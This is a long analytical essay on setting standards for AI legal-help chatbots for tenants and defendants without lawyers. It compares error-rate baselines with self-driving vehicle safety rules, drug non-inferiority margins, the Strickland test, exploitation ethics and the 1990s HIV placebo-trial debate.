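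Opponents can also use technology to bring more cases. Debt buyers can now make money from suing over smaller debts, the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom said in The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026). A National Center for State Courts report cited in the article raised the possibility that AI filing systems are partly behind an increase in debt claims. If the serious error rate among debtors without lawyers fell from 60% to 35%, but creditors sued 2,000 of them instead of 1,000, serious errors would rise from 600 to 700.

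Some benefits, such as filing an answer on time, should remain whatever the opponent does, because a landlord's software can't make a timely answer late. More than half of the Los Angeles tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of the cases ended in default judgment. Evaluators should count such gains separately from gains in argument or negotiation, which an opponent can more easily match.

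Self-represented people can also use AI to put pressure on the other side, which creates legal costs that a count of users' errors leaves out. A defence lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* described getting responses to court filings within an hour. Lawyers are advising companies to assess AI-assisted suits early to control the cost, according to Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*.

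Results for self-represented people in federal court have changed little so far. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), which summarises Shah and Levy's data, judges dismissed about 60% of their cases before AI and 63% since, and they still win fewer than 1%. This doesn't show that opponents' use of AI cancelled out a benefit, because the people filing and their claims have changed too. No study seems to measure the effect directly. A trial could start to measure it by recording which opponents use AI, but if only a few tenants have the tool, landlords will have little reason to adapt.

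### The same mistake in thousands of cases

Many lawyers working separately make varied mistakes, whereas one model can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. A 35% error rate still means 350 errors per 1,000 users on average, but the total is much less predictable with the model.

If users' errors were independent, the total would fall between about 320 and 380 in 95% of such groups. If shared causes, such as a change in the law that the model doesn't know about, produced a correlation of just 0.01 between any two users' errors, the range would widen to roughly 250 to 450. A test done before the law changed would not reveal this.

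Official chatbots can repeat errors too. In 2024, reporters found that New York City's chatbot told landlords they could discriminate against tenants with federal rent vouchers and gave businesses other illegal advice. The city had released it in autumn 2023 and took it down only in early 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Users may not all have received the same bad advice, though, since the city's auditors sometimes got different answers to identical questions.

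A faulty court form in England and Wales, which didn't involve AI, shows how many cases one mistake can affect. Vara (2016), in *Family Justice*, told Parliament that the calculator in an online divorce form had failed to deduct certain debts from people's net assets. The faulty versions had been online for more than two years in total. Staff checked 36,527 cases and found a wrong figure in 3,638, including 2,235 that had already closed. The error didn't necessarily change the outcome of those cases, because the form was only part of the evidence.

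The same case shows an advantage of one shared tool. Once officials learned of the fault, they put a corrected form online within four days, and they could trace the affected cases and write to the people involved. If hundreds of lawyers each made the same mistake, finding and correcting it would be much harder. But affected users can be traced only if someone keeps records, so a regulator could require the seller of a legal chatbot to record which version answered each user and to notify users when it discovers a serious error.

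Asking a second chatbot is a limited safeguard because models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked their wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to agree on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The models are now old and the questions weren't requests for legal advice, but a tenant who gets the same deadline from two chatbots shouldn't treat that as independent confirmation.

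Researchers call this problem "algorithmic monoculture". *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that a model can be more accurate than each alternative and still make a legal system worse if everyone relies on it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) looks for ways to train several accurate models that are less likely to all fail the same person. For someone with no other help, a more accurate tool is still the better choice, even if many others use it. The risk matters more to a state choosing one tool for all its courts. The state could keep another source of help, such as a staffed phone line, for people the tool fails.

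## Relative and absolute safety thresholds

Choosing a baseline determines whom to compare an AI with, but not how well the AI must do. Suppose a state compares a chatbot with tenants who have no lawyer and make a serious error in 60% of cases, as in the invented example. It could approve any chatbot with an error rate of 60% or less. It could require an error rate at least a third lower than the tenants', which means 40% or less. Or it could set a fixed limit, such as 30%, regardless of the tenants' error rate. A chatbot with a 35% error rate would meet both relative rules but not the fixed limit.

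Governments have worked through this choice in most detail for self-driving vehicles, where crashes are easier to count than legal mistakes.

### Three standards for self-driving vehicles

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, spent four years reviewing the rules for these vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), they considered requiring a self-driving vehicle to be:

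- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The average driver is the lowest bar, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone. The highest is a driver who never causes an accident, though even that driver's crash rate isn't zero because other people can hit them. Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the commissions recommended a law requiring ministers to publish a standard.

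The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Great Britain's roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The first aim uses the competent professional as its baseline, and the second uses the actual alternative across the whole road network.

A vehicle can meet either aim without meeting the other. If it replaced average drivers and was slightly safer than they are, it would make the roads safer even if it was worse than a careful driver. A vehicle as safe as a careful driver could still make the roads more dangerous if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

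### Why Britain chose the careful and competent driver

In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles that set the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers. The Act's wording, "equivalent to, or higher than", also allowed a higher minimum. One reason the government didn't choose one is that a higher standard has no settled definition. Industry respondents to its earlier questions objected that such a standard wouldn't be measurable, although other people suggested numerical versions, such as ten times safer than human drivers. Many of the behaviours people listed for a higher standard, such as spotting hazards early, were ones others had listed for a careful driver.

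Another reason was to match international rules. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations body adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires these systems to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The British government thought a stricter national standard would delay the vehicles and any safety benefits they bring.

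The government also considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain, police crash records are unreliable in some areas, and crashes can be counted only after a vehicle is on the road. The amount of driving needed to test a fleet against such a target is an obstacle. In the American cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Even a fleet with no such crashes would have to drive about 14 million miles (3 ÷ 0.21) before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower.

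The draft principles therefore describe behaviour. A vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, which defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A legal regulator could similarly define a competent housing lawyer as one whom a legal aid office would trust to supervise trainees. Good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee few crashes, so the government will also have to report each year on how the vehicles perform.

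In an earlier consultation on the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. According to the UK government, none of the opponents thought it too strict. In a later call for evidence, summarised by the Department for Transport, some respondents objected that a careful human is an unambitious target for a machine that never gets tired. Others thought the standard implied that the government accepted the current number of deaths.

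The wording is also vague. British law defines careless driving as falling below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and Cycling UK's *Self-driving vehicles* says the legal system applies such definitions very inconsistently. Engineers will struggle to build software to this standard if courts can't agree on what it means for a human driver.

### Which human drivers Waymo outperforms

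Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares them with all human drivers in the same areas, adjusts for the parts of each city where they drive most, and leaves out freeways.

An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo has also run its software in simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona.

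| Comparison | Human drivers | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crash data | All drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| IIHS study | All drivers in the same four cities | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Insurance claims | All drivers | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Insurance claims | Drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 90% fewer injury claims |
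| Simulations | People who were in fatal crashes | Avoided every crash in the role of the driver who started it, and 82% in the other driver's role |

None of these comparisons uses a careful and competent driver. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict" to test how well its software avoids collisions. But Waymo can't give that driver's crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Britain's tenth draft principle, which would require human comparison data to represent sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers, may run into the same problem.

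The existing figures still allow some comparison with careful drivers. If Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, careful drivers are safer than Waymo only if their reduction is even larger. That seems unlikely, because these counts include crashes that were someone else's fault, and careful people can't avoid all of those. But in San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Careful drivers could plausibly do that well, so the older data don't show whether Waymo is safer than they are on this measure.

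The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo reasonably responds that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Deaths are a bigger gap in the evidence because Waymo, by its own account, hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

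Britain's second aim also depends on what the rides replace. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, a million Waymo miles prevent 3.1 crashes if they replace human driving and add 0.67 if they are extra. Total crashes would therefore rise if Waymo added more than about 4.6 extra miles for each mile of human driving it replaced. Growth in total driving isn't the right measure, because if every passenger would otherwise have taken a train, car crashes would rise however little the total grew. That is the measure used on Waymo's website, according to which total driving would have to grow by over 80% for crashes to rise.

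### The case for accepting a small improvement

Waiting for safer self-driving vehicles has a downside, because people keep crashing in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by the American research organisation RAND, modelled the effects of waiting. According to Waymo's summary, it compared introducing vehicles only marginally safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that earlier introduction could prevent more harm.

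Whether approving slightly safer self-driving vehicles early saves lives overall depends on how long it delays better ones, if at all. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year. Replacing all of them now with vehicles that are 10% safer would save 100 lives a year, and vehicles that are 80% safer are five years away. If those arrive on schedule, early approval saves 500 lives. But if early crashes cause a backlash that delays the better vehicles, each year of delay causes 700 more deaths, so a delay of about eight and a half months would cancel the gain.

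The same reasoning applies to legal help, because an excellent chatbot released next year comes too late for a tenant who loses their home this year. Waiting does less harm where the tool is only slightly better than the help people already have, or where a much better version is a few months away.

People may also overlook the harm caused by human error because they are used to it. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that "we have expected autonomous vehicles (AVs) to be flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

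### The case for asking more of machines

Public acceptance is one reason to set a higher bar, since safe vehicles save lives only if people ride in them. A DG Cities survey cited in the British consultation found that raising the standard above that of a careful human could significantly increase support. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) found moderate support for the careful and competent standard in six workshops. Participants liked the standard more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

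The psychologist Azim Shariff and colleagues have linked such demands partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. The reasoning is sound for those who really do drive well, though many of these people must be overconfident. A machine that matches the average driver would make good drivers' journeys more dangerous, because their alternative is to drive themselves. A client with an excellent lawyer could fairly make the same objection to a chatbot that matches the average lawyer.

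A lower total can also hide harm to some people. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving vehicle safety, argues that fewer deaths overall shouldn't excuse shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. Cycling UK (2019) likewise told the Law Commissions that it expected self-driving vehicles to be better at avoiding cars than at avoiding cyclists and pedestrians, so they could reduce total casualties while endangering people outside cars. For example, if injuries to car occupants fell from 80 to 40 and injuries to cyclists rose from 20 to 30, the total would still fall from 100 to 70.

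That hasn't happened with Waymo. Compared with the human benchmark, it has had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Some respondents to the British call for evidence worried about whether the vehicles would recognise children and wheelchair users, and Waymo's published categories are too broad to show whether they do.

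### Fixed limits in engineering

Engineers often use absolute standards. Under American and European certification guidance for large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit doesn't depend on how often a human pilot would have crashed.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested treating a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard. Below that limit, companies should still keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. The road safety group PACTS wanted something similar for tests of self-driving vehicles, with public risk "as low as reasonably possible".

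A fixed limit doesn't loosen when human help gets worse. If a county cut its self-help centre and the error rate of tenants on their own rose from 60% to 70%, a chatbot with a 65% error rate would then pass a relative test but still fail a 40% limit. But a fixed limit can also block a tool that would help. A regulator can justify an extremely strict limit for aircraft partly because existing aircraft are already very safe, whereas tenants without lawyers have no comparably safe alternative.

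### Non-inferiority margins in drug trials

Drug researchers have a method for showing that a treatment is nearly as good as an existing one. Before the trial, they choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept in return for, say, a lower price or fewer side effects. Applied to error rates, a tool passes if:

AI's error rate − human error rate + margin of error < non-inferiority margin

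Suppose an office would accept a tool whose serious error rate is up to 5 percentage points higher than that of its overloaded lawyers. The lawyers make serious errors in 25% of cases and the tool in 26%. With 1,000 cases in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.8 points, so the tool could be up to 4.8 points worse and passes. With 500 cases in each group, it could be up to 6.4 points worse, so it fails.

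This is much better than approving the tool whenever the difference isn't statistically significant. With only 50 cases in each group, the 1-point gap would be far from significant, yet the tool could be 18 points worse. That rule would give sellers a reason to run small trials.

The choice of margin is still a judgement, and copying it from medicine could be a serious mistake. Researchers sometimes set the margin so that a new drug keeps at least half of the old drug's benefit over a placebo. In the example, overloaded lawyers lower the serious error rate from 60% to 25%, a benefit of 35 points. Under the same rule, an AI could make serious errors in 42.5% of cases, which is a terrible standard for replacing someone's lawyer.

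Small losses can also add up. If each version of a tool can have an error rate up to 5 percentage points higher than the last, the rate could rise from 25% to 60% in seven updates, and clients would be no better off than with no lawyer. A regulator can avoid this by comparing every version with the original human baseline.

### Why *Strickland* is a poor target for AI

Criminal defence has a legal minimum, which a company might propose as the standard for its software. Under *Strickland*, a lawyer is constitutionally ineffective only if their performance was unreasonable and there is a reasonable probability that their errors changed the result.

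Courts use this test to decide whether to undo a conviction or sentence. They have reasons to be reluctant, since retrials are expensive and witnesses forget, but those reasons don't justify approving faulty software before anyone has used it.

The test also doesn't count most mistakes. Suppose a tool misses a defence in 30 of 100 cases, but in 25 of those 30 the evidence is so strong that the client would have lost anyway. At most five clients could win a *Strickland* claim, so a company could report a violation rate of 5% for a tool that made a serious error in 30% of cases.

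The real number of successful claims would probably be even lower, because the client has to show that the error caused harm. In a dissent that Anderson and Heaton quote, Justice Marshall noted that evidence of the harm may be missing from the record because the lawyer was incompetent. If an AI never asks a client about witnesses, the case file won't show that a helpful witness existed.

The *Strickland* standard allows large differences in the quality of legal defense, as Philadelphia's murder cases show. Public defenders' clients were far less likely to get a life sentence than those with appointed counsel, but Anderson and Heaton doubt that even this gap would persuade a court to intervene. Courts judge one lawyer's conduct in one case, and in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a death sentence that relied mainly on statistics about race. An AI tool could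 do as badly as Philadelphia's appointed lawyers and still meet *Strickland* in most cases.

The Supreme Court has been stricter about some kinds of harm. In *Glover v. United States* (2001), it suggested that any extra time in jail can matter. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), a lawyer never told his client about an offer of a 90-day sentence, and the client got three years. The Court held that the right to effective counsel covers plea bargaining. Evaluators could use cases like these to write test questions, such as whether an AI tells the client about every offer before it expires.

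*Strickland* sets no minimum standard for most civil cases because it rests on the constitutional right to a lawyer in criminal cases. A state that wants a minimum standard for tenants' chatbots has to write one.

### Testing a combined rule

A state could combine these approaches and require a legal AI tool to:

- keep its serious error rate below a fixed limit
- make fewer serious errors than its users would otherwise suffer
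- leave no group of users, named in advance, with more serious errors than before

Britain's sixth draft principle comes close to the last requirement. It calls for safer roads for all without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The combined rule is stricter, because the word "disproportionate" allows some increase. The combined rule also settles a conflict that Utah's harm thresholds left open, because a tool must pass both the fixed test and the relative one.

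The table applies the rule to the invented example, with a fixed limit of 40%:

| Proposal | Serious errors with AI | Serious errors without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for tenants whom legal aid has turned away | 35% | 60% | Permit |
| Same chatbot for everyone, with 30% of users giving up an overloaded lawyer | 35% | 49.5% overall, 25% for those who had a lawyer | Block |
| Weaker chatbot for tenants with no lawyer | 50% | 60% | Block |
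| Chatbot for tenants with no lawyer that works badly in Spanish | 32% in English, 62% in Spanish | 60% | Permit in English only |
| AI that replaces overloaded public defenders | 24% | 25% | Permit, unless the limit is stricter |

Blocking the chatbot for everyone looks wasteful because the chatbot would reduce total errors, but offering it only to people without a lawyer would reduce them further. That restriction is harder to defend when someone knowingly gives up a lawyer to save $5,000, since a higher risk of error doesn't necessarily leave that person worse off. A state could allow such choices if the seller tells customers plainly how the chatbot's error rate compares with a lawyer's.

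The Spanish-language problem would be easy to miss. If a tenth of users wrote in Spanish, the chatbot's overall error rate would still be 35%.

The weaker chatbot is the hardest case. Blocking it would lead to 100 more serious errors per 1,000 tenants, all among people with no other help. That is worthwhile only if the block brings a better tool sooner. If a version with a 35% error rate would otherwise arrive in a year, the block would have to bring it forward by nearly five months to offset the added errors. A state with no reason to expect this should set a looser overall limit but keep strict limits for the worst mistakes, such as giving a tenant the wrong hearing date. The company could meet the strict limits by having the chatbot refer those questions to the court clerk.

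The more groups a state checks, the more likely a harmless tool is to fail at least one check by chance. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, that likelihood is about 64%. Small groups may also have too few cases for a meaningful result. It would be more practical to name a few groups with a particular reason for concern, such as people with limited English or people who would lose a lawyer, and to use a small non-inferiority margin for each.

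The public defender proposal passes because the 40% limit is far too loose for people with a right to a lawyer. Their limit should be the error rate of a competent professional, which nobody has measured.

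## Is it fair to judge AI for the poor by the help the poor get now

The combined rule would let a company offer tenants without lawyers a chatbot that makes serious errors in 35% of cases. Few paying clients would accept a lawyer with that record. Critics can fairly object that the chatbot passes only because these tenants have no one to help them. The rule would also make it easier to sell bad software to poor people when their government does less for them.

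Using the actual alternative as the baseline is still defensible because a tenant who understands the risk and chooses the chatbot cuts her chance of a serious error from 60% to 35%. A regulator who blocks the sale raises it back to 60%. Because she benefits from the sale and agreed to it, it is hard to say how it wrongs her.

### Unfair deals that leave people better off

The same reasoning comes up in debates about exploitation, where the usual examples are sweatshops and people who charge high prices for water after a disaster. It is known as the non-worseness claim, and the philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave it its original form. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) sets it out, dealing with someone can't be morally worse than leaving them alone if:

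- you have a right to leave them alone
- both of you gain from the deal
- both of you consent
- the deal harms nobody else

Wertheimer himself rejected the nonworseness claim, as Faraci notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019), and most philosophers who study exploitation doubt it too.

Even if the claim is true, some legal AI doesn't meet its conditions. Unlike a software company, which has no duty to help tenants, a state must provide a lawyer to a poor person charged with a felony, so a public defender's office can't use the claim to justify a chatbot. Consent is also doubtful when people can't judge what they are buying. *Access to A.I. Justice* (Simshaw, 2022) cites an experiment in which many internet users couldn't tell a real online legal service from a scam. Legal AI can also harm people who don't use it, such as an opponent who has to pay a lawyer to answer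 many hopeless motions.

A deal that meets all four conditions can still seem unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100, just because the captain has no choice. The captain is still better off buying the anchor than going without it. Similarly, suppose a seller of legal AI has a newer model that would cut the rate of serious errors in tenants' cases to 20% for an extra dollar per case, but sells tenants the old one because they have nowhere else to go. The tenants still gain, but they can reasonably complain.

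Lawyers already work under a rule that conflicts with the non-worseness claim. An American lawyer can usually turn a poor client away. But a lawyer who takes the case for free owes that client competent work, and can't excuse a missed deadline by saying the client would otherwise have had no lawyer. Philosophers call this an interaction principle, because dealing with someone creates duties to them that you wouldn't otherwise have.

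Matt Zwolinski, who defends sweatshops, thinks it is unfair to impose extra duties on people who are already doing more than they have to. He and Benjamin Powell add that workers can waive those duties to get the job. A user who clicks past a chatbot's warning does roughly the same. But lawyers generally can't have clients waive malpractice claims in advance unless another lawyer advises the client.

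Faraci offers a way to accept part of each side's case. An employer who pays unfairly low wages may be acting wrongly even though the worker gains, but outsiders should still avoid doing anything that would end the job. Benjamin Ferguson finds it paradoxical for a principle meant to protect workers to forbid something that helps them. Faraci replies that Ferguson's objection assumes only results matter, when treating people fairly may matter in itself.

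If Faraci is right, a regulator can be justified in allowing the 35% chatbot because a ban would leave tenants worse off, even if the company is wrong to sell it when it could easily sell a better one.

The regulator may also be able to get tenants a better deal. A monopolist might respond to a ban on unfair terms by offering fair ones, while a seller in a competitive market could not. Suppose the error rate is 35% with the company's AI and 60% without it. A state then requires a rate of 20%, and the company will either meet it or leave. The requirement reduces expected errors only if the company is more than 62.5% likely to meet it, since 0.625 × 20% + 0.375 × 60% = 35%.

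### HIV trials that gave some women a placebo

In the 1990s, medical researchers argued bitterly over whether they could judge a treatment against the care poor people already got. In 1994 an American trial known as 076 showed that the drug AZT (zidovudine) greatly reduced the risk that a pregnant woman with HIV would pass it to her baby. The treatment cost about $800 per mother. Researchers then tested a shorter, cheaper course of AZT in poorer countries, mostly in Africa, and nearly all of these trials gave the control group a placebo.

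In the New England Journal of Medicine, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, physicians at an American advocacy group, called 15 of the studies unethical and said that researchers had largely ignored safer methods, according to Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard*. Lurie and Wolfe wanted to compare the short course with the full 076 treatment. In an editorial in the same issue, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, Angell (1997) argued that researchers may use a placebo only when no effective treatment exists, and that otherwise they owe the control group the best known treatment.

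Harold Varmus and David Satcher headed the two American health agencies that sponsored the studies. In *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997), they argued that pregnant women with HIV where the studies took place ordinarily got no drug to protect their babies, so a placebo left them no worse off. They also argued that a placebo group gives a definitive answer about safety and effectiveness in the place where the study happens.

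There were reasons to think the place mattered. AZT can worsen anaemia, which was much more common in the poorer countries than among the women in the 076 trial. The 076 treatment required mothers to stop breastfeeding, which is difficult where clean water is scarce. It also had to begin before most pregnant women in the poorer countries first came to a clinic. These countries spent roughly $8 per person on health care, and the treatment cost 100 times that.

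Suppose a quarter of babies catch HIV without treatment, the short course halves that, and a trial has 200 women in each group. About 50 babies catch HIV in the placebo group and 25 in the short-course group. No mother or baby is worse off than if the researchers had never come. But the researchers knew of a drug that would probably have prevented many of those 50 infections, and they chose not to give it.

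In February 1998 the American health agency CDC announced that the shorter treatment could halve transmission (Rutter 1998). It cost $50, according to The New York Review of Books, which Thailand could afford. African countries would find that harder, since $50 was still over six times what they spent per person. The argument rightly continued after the good result, because a trial can produce useful knowledge and still wrong the people in it.

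*Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research* (London, 2001) points out a problem with the critics' own proposal. Doctors had good reason to expect the short course to work less well than the full one, so a rule against giving anyone a treatment expected to be inferior would have ruled out the short course too. The same rule would prevent anyone from testing a cheaper treatment that is only somewhat worse than the best.

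### The Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association took the critics' side in 2000, when it revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its ethical rules for medical research. Under paragraph 29 of the new version, which made no exception for poor countries, researchers were supposed to test a new method against the "best current" one and could use a placebo only where no proven method existed.

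Many specialists disliked the change. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* quotes a description of it as "out of touch with contemporary thinking". Guidelines from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an American national commission and the United Nations AIDS programme contradicted it, according to *Microbicides Development Programme*, a paper about a later HIV trial in Tanzania.

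Wendler, Emanuel and Lie (2004), in *The standard of care debate*, proposed a compromise. Ethics committees should start by requiring the best methods available anywhere in the world. They should allow something less only if:

- the science requires it
- the research is relevant to the community that hosts it
- that community benefits enough
- the study harms neither the participants nor the community

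In a second article with the same main title, *The standard of care debate*, Lie and colleagues showed that every national and international committee that examined the requirement to provide the best care available worldwide had rejected it. This describes professional opinion in 2004 well, but it doesn't show that the women in the placebo groups got what they were owed.

The World Medical Association has since softened its rule. The 2024 text still makes the best proven treatment the default comparison, but it allows a placebo where there are compelling scientific reasons for one and participants would face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from missing the best treatment. The first condition is weak on its own, because a placebo may give the clearest scientific answer and still be unfair to the people asked to take it. The condition about harm is much stronger. HIV infection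 is serious and irreversible, so on a plain reading the current text would rule out the placebo trials of the 1990s.

### The help a community could provide

London thinks the right baseline is the best care that a community could achieve with reasonable effort and keep up over time. He rejects both the baseline that defenders of the placebo trials used, which was the care people in poor countries received, and Angell's, which was the care rich countries provide.

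London calls two places "clinically comparable" for a treatment if the second can attain and sustain a working equivalent of whatever made the treatment effective in the first, including the money, staff, clean water and local customs it depends on. If the places are comparable, researchers in the second may not cite the lack of that treatment as a reason to use a placebo.

This standard removes the most troubling feature of the actual alternative. An oppressed group may lack a cheap, simple treatment because its government oppresses it. If researchers only had to match the care the group now gets, that oppression would make it acceptable to give its members a placebo. The requirement that care be sustainable also protects poor communities from trials whose results would mainly help rich ones. The same problem could arise in law if a company tested a chatbot on poor tenants and then sold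 the improved version only to law firms.

It isn't always clear what a community could achieve. London cites Schüklenk and Ashcroft's observation that this may depend on how far profitable drug companies can be made to cut their prices. The 076 treatment cost $800 partly because someone chose that price. The price of legal help also depends on decisions about who may provide it.

Researchers have also used the local-conditions defence inside the United States. In the 1990s the Kennedy Krieger Institute tested cheaper, partial ways of dealing with lead paint in Baltimore homes where children lived. A Maryland court compared the study to the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. According to *The Politics of Risk*, defenders compared it instead to the AZT trials and argued that the right control group was people without access to the full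 standard of care. By London's test, this defence is weaker in Baltimore than in Uganda, because a rich country could more easily have paid to make the homes safe.

That objection applies to legal help too. New York City already gives free lawyers to low-income tenants, so other rich cities would struggle to show that they couldn't do the same. The Legal Services Corporation said in 2026 that addressing low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs would cost $2 billion, or about $6 for each person in the country.

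Finding the lawyers would take longer than finding the money. Simshaw cites a 2021 survey that counted 10,479 civil legal aid lawyers in the United States, just over one for every 10,000 people with incomes below twice the poverty line. One full-time lawyer could represent about 170 households a year if each took 12.4 hours, as in the Massachusetts housing court trial. A rich city could probably provide a lawyer for every poor tenant facing eviction within several years, but not for every civil legal problem. London's test therefore supports comparing an eviction chatbot with having no lawyer today, but not indefinitely.

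The test also matters to a county that wants to run a trial in which only some tenants get a chatbot. Legal aid offices can fairly hold a lottery for lawyers because they have too few for everyone. Giving a chatbot to one more person costs very little, so the county needs a different justification for withholding it. Genuine doubt about whether the chatbot helps, which medical researchers call equipoise, would be enough if the county couldn't reasonably offer lawyers instead. If early results clearly show a benefit, the county should give the control group the chatbot too.

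### Three ways to get a two-tier system

Simshaw, a law professor, found three different fears about how AI could divide legal services into a good tier and a bad one:

| Better served | Worse served | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| People who can pay for human lawyers | People who get only inferior software | Society comes to accept software as the normal help for the poor |
| Clients of large firms with powerful AI | People with cheaper lawyers, basic software or no help | Only large firms can afford to buy and adapt the best tools |
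| People who can afford a lawyer | People who can't | AI changes too little |

The fear about inferior software bears most directly on the choice of baseline. A lawyer adapts to the client, can fight an opponent aggressively and answers to a disciplinary system. Software may do none of this, and its users may never find out that it failed them. Some scholars also worry that legal aid offices will use software to decide which applicants get a lawyer and which get self-help. That would undermine any comparison with people who have no lawyer, because the software would partly determine who goes without one.

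The fear that only large firms will have good AI seems less justified than it did in 2022. Anyone can now use a capable chatbot cheaply, and most legal aid professionals surveyed in Illinois reported using AI in 2025. Large firms still have more staff to adapt the tools and check the results, so they may benefit more.

AI can narrow the gap between rich and poor by one measure and widen it by another. Suppose it cuts the serious error rate from 60% to 35% for people without lawyers and from 10% to 2% for clients of well-funded lawyers. The difference shrinks from 50 percentage points to 33, but the ratio grows from six to more than 17. It would be perverse to deny the poorer group its improvement because the ratio grew. However, a tenant who faces a well-funded landlord in court could still end up worse off, because the landlord's side improves too.

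Simshaw's article recommends schemes like Utah's sandbox, and argues that developers should decide how much to rely on AI based on the user, the legal issue and the process involved. It doesn't conclude that states should keep AI away from poor people.

### Whether AI leads governments to fund fewer lawyers

According to Simshaw, people who work on access to justice worry that spending on software will signal that society has abandoned full representation for the poor, and that in-person help will decline. If either happened, the chatbot would worsen the baseline of human help that made it look good by comparison.

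A cut in legal aid after chatbots arrived wouldn't be enough to confirm these predictions. For example, the White House's 2026 proposal to end the Legal Services Corporation's grants repeated one the first Trump administration made in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so the idea doesn't depend on AI.

Funding cuts can also lead to more use of technology. In a 2012 article that Simshaw quotes, Cabral and colleagues wrote that people often look to technology for savings when courts and legal services lose funding. So if a study found less money for lawyers in places with more legal software, the cuts could have led to the software. A budget document that gave AI as the reason for a cut would be much better evidence that AI leads to cuts. So would a comparison of similar states that showed legal aid funding falling in those that had introduced an official chatbot but not in the others.

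A freeze would be harder to notice than a cut, because no lawyer loses a job. In the invented example, 700 of the 1,000 people have no lawyer. Giving those 700 the chatbot would reduce total serious errors from 495 to 320, while giving them lawyers, even overloaded ones, would reduce the total to 250. If the chatbot led the state to drop a plan to hire those lawyers, there would be 70 more serious errors than if the plan had gone ahead.

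But the plan might have failed anyway. Let q be the chance that, without the chatbot, the state would have hired the lawyers. The expected number of errors without the chatbot is then:

495 − 245q

This is below 320 only if q is above about 71%, so even a chatbot that was certain to end the plan would increase expected errors only if the plan had been more than about 71% likely to succeed. Few American states are that close to giving every poor person a lawyer. A city that has already voted to fund lawyers for its tenants may be that close, and it has good reason to be wary of a company that offers software as a cheaper substitute.

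### Who loses from a ban

Legal help was unequal long before AI. Banning a chatbot wouldn't reduce what rich clients can buy, but it would hurt people who have no lawyer. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warned that stopping exploitative deals can leave vulnerable people with "an even worse fate than being exploited".

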